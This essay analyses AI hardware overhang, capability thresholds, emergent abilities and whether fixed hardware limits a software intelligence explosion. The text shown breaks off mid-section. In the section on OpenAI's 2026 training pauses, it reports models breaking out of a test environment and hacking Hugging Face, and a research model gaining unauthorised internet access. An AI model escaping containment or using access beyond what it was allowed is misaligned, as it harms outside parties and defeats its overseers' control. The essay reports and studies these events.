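Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, and running it takes about 2. Both require a pass forward through the model, but training also requires a pass backward to work out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much. A cluster that trains on D tokens in T seconds could therefore generate 3 × D ÷ T tokens a second at the same utilisation. If each copy writes r tokens a second,

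number of copies = 3 × D ÷ (T × r)

The size of the model and the number of chips cancel out in an estimate of how many copies the training cluster could run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The cluster processes 1.9 million tokens a second during training, so it could generate about 5.8 million a second afterwards. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second (roughly 450 words a minute), the cluster could run about 580,000 copies at once.

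devrandom's *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) reaches an even higher number by a different route. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on clusters of about 24,000 GPUs, and devrandom estimates that one H100 can generate 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version. At 40 tokens a second each, a whole cluster could run 1.2 million copies. The number is so high because the cluster is large for a model of that size. At the same utilisation, it could train the model on 15 trillion tokens in about 11 days.

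Real throughput would be lower. Generating text usually leaves processors waiting for memory, so utilisation falls below what the same chips achieve in training. If utilisation were a tenth as high, the 580,000 copies would become 58,000. The figure of 2 FLOP per parameter also omits the computation used for attending to earlier text, which grows as a task gets longer. An AI agent also has to read documents and the results of its own actions, and it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning for each useful page.

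Larger models push the number of copies up again. A commenter on an AI Impacts post points out that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, because developers train larger models on more text. In the formula, D triples, so the number of copies also triples if the training run takes the same time.

Even so, the end of a training run usually adds only moderately to what a developer can do, because the developer already runs earlier models on other chips. If a training run occupies two fifths of a developer's compute, the capacity for running models rises by two thirds when the run ends, which equals 1.3 years of price-performance growth at 49 percent a year. The developer loses that capacity when it starts the next run.

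It is also unclear how much a million copies could achieve together. In the comments on devrandom's post, one reader doubted that 100,000 copies of GPT-4 would be as intelligent as a GPT-7, and expected them to resemble human organisations, which do much more work than one person but aren't much smarter. Another noted that identical copies might share the same blind spots. According to devrandom, the copies would have a compensating advantage because a developer can train one copy on something new and send the update to the rest. That would help most with work that divides into many parallel tasks. When each step depends on the last, a faster copy is more useful than additional copies.

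### Replacing a slightly worse system

AI Impacts accepts that one advanced system could quickly be copied many times, but denies that this would cause a jump in capability. Nearly all software costs far more to write than to copy. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose 100,000 copies of a system each complete 100 tasks a day, and each copy of a new version completes 105. Total output rises 5 percent, just as it would with a single copy. But if no earlier version could do these tasks at all, output would go from zero to over ten million tasks a day. The sudden improvement in software causes this increase, and the stock of hardware makes it enormous in absolute terms. AI Impacts concludes that easy copying may amplify an existing discontinuity, but that it is hard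 to see how copying could introduce one.

In a more elaborate version of the overhang argument, searching for a good AI design may take much more computing power than training the resulting system, which in turn takes much more than running it. By the time researchers have enough computing power for the search, they could train and run vast numbers of systems. AI Impacts gives the same answer, that each new design would replace a slightly worse one, though it finds it more plausible than with the simpler version that it has misunderstood some stronger form of the argument.

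This reply assumes that a slightly worse system exists. If a single missing insight separates useless systems from powerful ones, no system built before its discovery can make good use of the hardware. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls such an insight a "missing gear" and gives the example of whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain in software. An emulation that is 99 percent finished would presumably have far less than 99 percent of the abilities of a finished one.

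AI capability could also jump if only a few breakthroughs are left, because each would then cover a large part of the remaining distance. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts three major paradigms in AI so far, the latest being deep learning, and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs, such as the transformer. It classes the remaining number as "few" if AI needs at most two more paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs.

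Recent history fits AI Impacts' view better. The transformer replaced LSTMs that already did the same tasks, and it put developers less than three years ahead of the combined trend in software and compute. Today's systems do paid work on nearly all the best AI chips, and the rise in chip rental prices during 2026 suggests that few of those chips are idle. In that sense the fourth premise looks true. However, chips that are busy can still be used inefficiently, and nobody can measure how much an undiscovered idea would improve their performance.

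### Modern chess programs on old computers

Researchers can test for hardware overhang in chess retrospectively by running modern software on older machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, could examine, to imitate slower computers. The program played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a simulated 486, a desktop processor from 1994. In 1997, IBM still needed a supercomputer to beat him.

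The same author repeated the experiment with a published method in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Stockfish played long series of games against a copy of itself that had half the thinking time. The author used the difference in results to calculate the loss in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, then halved the time again. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2,860.

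| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, about nine years before the programs people ran on home computers did, in about 2006. The gap was around 15 years in the first experiment. It shrank mainly because the author now used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of inferring it from general ratings of processor speed.

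If someone had released Stockfish 8 in 1997, computer chess would therefore have jumped about nine years ahead. But the program came out in 2016, after programmers had made many improvements over two decades. The best home-computer programs improved fairly steadily from a rating of 1631 in 1984 until they surpassed the best humans around 2005. Chess had a large overhang the whole time, but no single improvement used enough of it to cause a jump of that size. Any field with improving algorithms has an overhang like this in hindsight.

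The ratings also show that extra hardware can add little to a system that is already strong. A 16-fold increase from 4,300 to 68,000 positions per move adds about 900 points, while a 16-fold increase from 1.1 million to 17.5 million adds 97. This flattening may be partly specific to Stockfish, since results for another program, Houdini 3, looked quite different.

Chess programs based on neural networks, which resemble modern AI more closely, ran worse on old machines. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. Some old computers may lack the memory to run such a program. If advanced AI similarly depends on a new type of chip, most existing machines will be useless for it, and the overhang will be smaller than a count of the world's computers suggests.

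### Catching up after a pause

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman, considers what would happen if a policy limited training compute and then ended. In one simple model, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume progress at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

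A full catch-up is less likely because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. AI products also bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research, and a pause would weaken these effects. Catch-up depends, too, on how the pause ends. A ban that expires on a fixed date, or that a court strikes down, could let developers use all the accumulated hardware at once, while a gradually rising ceiling would phase it in.

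Even a full catch-up after a three-year pause would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, because capability would return to its old trend without rising above it. An overhang of this kind therefore can't be a counterexample to the hardware argument's conclusion. The catch-up could still be dangerous, because society would have to absorb three years of progress in perhaps a few months.

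Estimates of how much overhang could accumulate during a pause vary widely. In the comments on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, one reader assumed three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, for a 64-fold improvement. Equally fast progress in algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending brought the total to about 32,000-fold. Growth rates measured in recent years give a much smaller total. Price-performance growing 49 percent a year would improve 3.3-fold in three years, and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year would improve 27-fold. With the same eightfold rise in spending, the total is about 700-fold. This assumes that a pause would not affect these trends.

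### Jeffrey Heninger's search

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies whose progress had stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while some important input kept improving. To count as a precedent, a technology then had to progress unusually fast until it returned to its old trend. He searched a database with 135 entries on costs and production and the 21 case studies from AI Impacts' work on discontinuities, and looked at several hundred graphs in all.

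The closest match to a hardware overhang was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939, when war shifted industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend. Few people cared enough about the record to spend much on it, and Heninger suspects that someone would have used a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

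He also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing methods improved. He could not find comparable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which gives no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

Optical cables followed the expected curve most closely, with a steady trend, a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. Heninger excluded them because the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at the same time. Optical cables are therefore a poor precedent for a government ban but a better one for the missing-gear argument, since the first two changes would have achieved little without the third. Even in this case, progress caught up with its trend but did not exceed it.

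Heninger concluded that technologies do not typically develop an overhang after an outside interruption. His search is useful but far from decisive, because the lack of good examples may partly reflect how rarely important technologies have stopped completely for several years and then restarted without restrictions. He thinks restrictions could also remain after a pause in AI, since governments seldom repeal regulations in full. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), and strict guidelines replaced it the following year.

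### Altman's case for moving early

Some people concerned about AI's dangers have used the idea of an overhang to argue for building AI sooner. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he added that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. One reason he gave was that shorter timelines would probably leave "less of a compute overhang". This matches Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which the first system leaves little hardware to spare.

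Readers of that passage questioned its reasoning. One pointed out that developers could still spend much more, so there would be plenty of computing power to buy if AI arrived very soon. The largest known training run grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, which supports this objection. The same reader also distinguished ten years of continuous research from ten years in which research stops. Developers who keep working can use better chips as they appear, so a long timeline would not necessarily leave a large stock of unused hardware.

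Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject Altman's argument more fundamentally in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might be just clever enough to discover much better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of faster systems could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such gains because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. They add that if training is what requires so much hardware, the same hardware can run large numbers of fast AIs once training ends.

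The point about freed hardware counts against Altman's argument no matter how early AI arrives. Even a developer who uses every available chip to train the first AGI can run many copies of it on those chips the next day. As AI Impacts argues, whether these copies would cause a jump depends on how much worse the previous systems were, and therefore on whether such thresholds exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse Altman of insincerity because he went on to build far more computing hardware. He tried to raise $7 trillion only about a year after the post. That is good evidence that fear of an overhang did not guide his decisions, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. New chips also add little to an overhang if companies immediately put them to good use with existing AI, as OpenAI has tried to do.

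### Whether chips would keep improving

Any overhang after a pause also depends on chip makers continuing to improve their products while their customers wait. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives AI progress, including chips, research, software tools and trained staff. Companies would build fewer factories, spend less on new designs and need time to recover afterwards. Heninger agrees, and contrasts AI with his best example, record-breaking cars. Those cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers did not need them, whereas AI is one of the main markets for GPUs.

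Several readers replied that governments would most likely restrict only the largest training runs. People would still use existing models, which would require many chips, and smaller-scale research on algorithms could continue. One reader added that chip makers plan so far ahead that research spending might not fall for several years.

The size of the overhang therefore depends on the scope of the ban. A cap on the largest training runs would leave most demand for chips in place, since the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, and use part of that to serve customers. A ban on running advanced models would hurt chip makers much more than it would have in 2023, because spending on AI chips has grown so much since then. Narrower bans, which governments are more likely to adopt, would leave a larger overhang than broad ones.

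### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

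The second pause came in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company had stopped using its frontier models internally.

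OpenAI appears to have kept much of its hardware in use, at least during the first pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI later said that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since January 2025 in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold (Fortune, 2026). Researchers may have used the chips that run would have needed, but AI agents were also taking over more of the work, which could explain the increase by itself.

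There is no public evidence that either pause led to a later surge, and interruptions this short give little reason to expect one. OpenAI's rivals and suppliers carried on as before. At 49 percent a year, price-performance improves about 1.5 percent in two weeks, far too little to show up in the next model's capabilities.

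## Capability thresholds

Whether idle hardware can cause a jump depends on whether capability has thresholds. The third premise is that capability responds smoothly to effective compute, which would mean it has no thresholds.

A threshold could arise in how people measure a system, in what the system can do, or in the consequences of using it. A test that gives no credit for partly correct work can show a sudden rise in scores even when the system improves gradually. A system can also acquire a skill suddenly, which directly contradicts the premise. Gradual improvement can have sudden consequences, for example when a machine takes over the last step that still required a person.

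### Fifty steps without a mistake

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 95 to 99 percent raises the success rate from about 8 percent to about 61 percent, so a system that usually failed now usually succeeds.

The next table assumes that the error rate per step halves every year.

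| Year | Error rate per step | Success on the 50-step task | Longest task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 5% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 5 | 0.63% | 73% | 111 steps |
| 6 | 0.31% | 86% | 221 steps |

The error rate halves in both years, but the success rate rises by 0.5 percentage points in the first year and 7.2 in the second. At the first year's rate, the second gain would have taken 14 years, so by AI Impacts' measure it is a discontinuity of 13 years.

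There is a limit to how sharply success on a multi-step task can rise as the error rate per step falls. To go from 10 to 90 percent success, that error rate has to fall 21- or 22-fold, or about four and a half halvings, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. A task with more steps needs a lower error rate before success starts to rise, but the rise is no steeper.

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a system gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with 50 percent success is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps. The paper argues that tests made of short questions can hide progress. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 98.75 to 99.4 percent barely changes the score on such a test, but it roughly doubles the length of task the system can complete.

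The formula assumes that reliability stays constant during the task and that the system never corrects a mistake. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as they received one word at a time. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent success within 15 turns, though it almost always got the first step right. Reliability declined partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Models trained to reason before answering avoided that problem. When models had to do several steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100, a large jump on one narrow measure.

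On realistic tasks, success rates fall more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. The evaluation group METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and calls the length at which a model succeeds half the time its *time horizon*. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time is 4 to 6 times shorter than the time horizon. It would be only about 3 times shorter if errors were constant and independent, as the formula assumes.

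Researchers disagree about the reason. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that this chance probably falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot settle the question. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the average curve flattens even when the chance of failure within each task is constant or rising.

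For thresholds, the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length matters more than its cause. If METR's fitted curve keeps its shape as models improve, the time horizon has to double six to eight times before success on tasks of a given length rises from 10 to 90 percent. That would take three and a half to four and a half years at the 2025 paper's doubling time of about seven months, or two to three years if the horizon doubled every four months.

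### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started a long dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. The paper defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ FLOP.

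On MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. The improvement spans a 30- to 50-fold increase in compute, so although it looks abrupt on a chart, a developer whose training compute grew 4.2-fold a year would need well over two years to make that increase.

Predicting which abilities would emerge with more compute was a bigger problem. The largest GPT-3 model could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with about eight times the compute and no major design change.

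In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the score behaves like the 50-step task. When they counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that gave full credit or none. The researchers also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

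Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because they also saw them on multiple-choice tests. Three later groups looked for thresholds that remain when the metric changes, and all found some.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes on the same data and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, the models improved from the beginning. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems, they stayed at chance until their *loss*, the average error in predicting text, fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the same threshold appeared in a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the right answer. After the threshold, however, performance climbed gradually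 rather than jumping.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values, and all were tested on adding longer numbers than those in their training data. At many sizes the models split into a group that had learned the method and a group that hadn't, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. The chance that a model learned the method rose fairly gradually with size, so a chart with one model at each size can show a jump that is partly due to luck. There was also a real minimum depth, since models with fewer than three layers never learned the method.

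*Checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, show such a change as it happens. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from run to run, but larger models learned the task earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in which earlier words the model drew on. Copying this pattern into the preceding checkpoint immediately gave it most of the ability.

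Individual skills can therefore appear suddenly, at least in models far smaller than today's leading ones. Overall capability can still rise smoothly if a model learns thousands of skills at different and partly random times. It would jump only if many valuable skills depended on the same missing mechanism. Du and colleagues' four tests share a threshold, which is weak evidence that some skills do depend on a common mechanism, but crossing that threshold produced no jump.

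### ARC-AGI-3 and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks, rose by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year in 2025 and 2026. However, the best ARC-AGI-3 score under like-for-like conditions rose from about 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a narrow set of skills. AI agents have to explore unfamiliar games without instructions, work out the rules and goals, and plan their moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the model with the record score, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

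The index estimates one underlying capability from scores on many benchmarks. Like the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, it treats each benchmark's score as an S-shaped function of that capability. As capability grows, scores on a hard benchmark stay near zero at first, rise quickly when capability reaches the benchmark's difficulty, and then flatten near 100 percent. The index can therefore rise steadily even when scores on individual benchmarks rise suddenly, and one benchmark among dozens can move the index only a little.

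The S-curve alone may not explain a rise this fast. Going from 0.5 to 62.7 percent multiplies the odds by more than 300, while the index rose by about seven points. If general capability had caused the whole rise, ARC-AGI-3's curve would have to be very steep, climbing from 10 to 90 percent within five or six index points, or about four months. Developers probably also improved the particular skills that the games require.

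Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when the harness let it keep its previous reasoning and compress long histories. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves its reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Comparing 99.9 percent with an earlier standard score, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, would overstate how much the models improved.

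The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent doesn't have this problem and probably reflects a real gain in learning new games. The Epoch index, a broader metric of the kind AI Impacts would check, shows no matching jump, but it could miss a sudden advance in an ability that few of its benchmarks test.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known argument for thresholds in intelligence itself comes from evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on If Anyone Builds It that the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual but very fast by evolutionary standards. The step from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was faster still, and other animals could not adapt to either. If a modest biological change had such large effects, a modest improvement in AI might too.

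AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, not for skills like science and engineering, at which humans now excel. It is unclear that humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at prospering in this sense. If evolution had selected for skills like science and engineering, it might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse than humans at them. The human advantage may also come largely from groups. Language lets people share discoveries, so small differences between individuals can add up to large differences between societies.

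This reply is more convincing for skills that developers deliberately pursue than for skills that nobody is aiming at. AI companies test their models on programming and mathematics and train them to improve, so before they build a model that programs very well, they are likely to build one that is slightly worse. But language models learn mainly by predicting text, and Wei and colleagues note that this training did not explicitly include the tasks on which they found emergent abilities.

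The analogy is also little help in estimating how much hardware a threshold would require. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees. If size explained the difference in ability and corresponded to training compute, AI developers would make the same increase in about nine months at 4.2-fold growth a year. They have already made many threefold increases, and most brought ordinary progress on broad measures. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that AI has yet to reach the critical range. But they also say explicitly that the human transition was not discontinuous, so their example is better evidence for fast change than for a break in the trend.

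### Automating the last human step

A threshold can have large consequences even if nothing unusual happens inside the AI system. Suppose a process has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and automating a step makes it 100 times faster. With nine steps automated, the process takes about 65 minutes, roughly nine times faster than with none. Automating the tenth step cuts the time to six minutes, making the process about 11 times faster again, even though that step is no harder than the others.

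*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses the same arithmetic to argue against explosive growth. If only nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster, so a single remaining bottleneck is enough to hold back progress. The formula implies both slow progress while the bottleneck remains and very fast progress when it disappears.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect few jumps of this kind. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the first such guns would be so expensive that buyers gained little. Bullet speed might jump without a jump in the value buyers got for their money. The argument holds only if people know where the threshold is and what crossing it would take. But GPT-3's developers did not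 know that scale alone would overcome their model's difficulty with word meanings.

People also rarely have to hand over a whole job at once. Drivers used computers for navigation long before cars could drive themselves. AI Impacts concedes that some advantages can't be gained by handing over part of a job. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives unsafely. Speed is also the relevant advantage in the ten-step process.

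Different processes in an economy will become fully automated at different times, which spreads out the effect. A sudden change is more likely if many processes can't be fully automated until AI gains the same ability, such as reliably checking its own work, or if AI research becomes fully automated, because that would speed up the improvement of AI.

### Exponential hardware and linear gains

Thorstad objects to the idea of rapid progress because performance tends to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware, computers would have become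 about 33 million times more intelligent over that period, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends largely on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means that the stronger player scores about ten times as much as the weaker one. A program that gains 50 rating points every year improves linearly in rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by 1.33 every year. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a metric that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, published a year after his paper, is a plausible candidate, since it doubled about every seven months.

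The table of 50-step tasks shows the same ambiguity within a single system. Reliability per step rises by smaller and smaller amounts, success on the whole task follows an S-curve, and the longest feasible task doubles every year. Depending on the column, someone could argue that progress is slowing, sudden or exponential. It is sensible to measure a discontinuity on a scale where past progress was roughly a straight line. The logarithm of the error rate is such a scale, and the 13-year jump disappears when progress is measured that way.

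Changing to a continuous scale, however, would not remove a jump if a skill really went from absent to present with nothing in between. Rescaling also doesn't show how much an improvement matters. Measuring that requires a unit with a practical meaning, such as hours of human work replaced or the cost of a finished task. "33 million times more intelligent" has no such unit, so it is hard to argue from.

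Linear gains are also smooth, so Thorstad's evidence supports the third premise, though it weakens the case for fast progress. He accepts that emergent abilities are real but thinks they alone give little reason to expect superintelligence.

Even on a fixed scale, the gain from more hardware varies. In the Stockfish experiment, doubling the hardware multiplied the program's odds against the same program on half the hardware by about seven at the weakest level tested, but by only 1.2 at the strongest.

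## Whether fixed hardware would stop a software intelligence explosion

If AI systems take over AI research, the supply of research labour could grow far faster than the supply of chips. This might cause a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. Capability would then grow rapidly even if hardware price-performance did not improve.

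People who doubt that a software intelligence explosion could happen on fixed hardware point out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. They also cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI chip capacity, which is less than a doubling every six months. A developer that automated its research could multiply its labour hundreds of times in six months, but most of the new researchers might have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

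### The feedback condition

If A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is the amount researchers add to it each year, its growth rate is Ȧ ÷ A. This rate rises only if Ȧ increases by a larger percentage than A. With compute and human labour held fixed, acceleration therefore sustains itself if a 1 percent rise in A increases Ȧ by more than 1 percent.

A affects Ȧ in two ways. Once researchers have found the easy improvements, the next ones are usually harder to find. But better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Economists call the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent rise in another an *elasticity*. If C is AI capability and ε(A→C) is the elasticity of C with respect to A, Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as

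ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(C→Ȧ) × ε(A→C) > 1

If the left side is 1.1, the yearly improvement grows 2.14-fold when efficiency doubles, so the growth rate rises by 7 percent and the next doubling comes sooner. If the left side is 0.9, the growth rate falls by 7 percent with each doubling, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

The first elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software have also found it too low to sustain acceleration by itself. An explosion therefore depends on the contribution of AI researchers. Fixed hardware could lower ε(C→Ȧ), because smarter AI adds little to the pace of research if every project is waiting for experimental results.

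The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. If AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process, the remaining parts eventually limit overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They count a new capability as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

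They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same hardware can run two AI researchers. The pace of later doublings depends on how many papers each one requires.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months per doubling | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Growth is steady |
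| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | Progress accelerates |

Research gets harder in all three cases, but in the last one the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If that trend continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In practice, r has to fall as software approaches the maximum efficiency physically possible on the hardware.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Even an r of 0.7 would allow fast progress for a time. If the first doubling again took a month, the next three would take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

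Researchers estimate r from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research workforce. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates they cite range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that these studies miss, they give a best guess of about 1 to 4.

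But hardware was growing throughout the years these studies cover, so researchers could run more experiments each year, and each larger generation of computers gave them new easy improvements to find. Neither would happen with fixed hardware, so Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate to about 0.5 to 2.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes a similar correction in explicit steps, starting from the image-recognition estimate.

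| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales with easy improvements left | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can automate research | 1.2 |

The two adjustments for fixed hardware reduce r from 4 to 1.7. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the final value is between 0.4 and 3.6, with about a 60 percent chance that it exceeds 1. Most of the steps rest on judgement, and a moderate change to any one of them could move the central estimate below 1.

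### How far labour can replace compute

The adjustments to r assume that a larger research workforce would keep adding to progress when compute does not grow. Whether it would depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics called a constant-elasticity production function:

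research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

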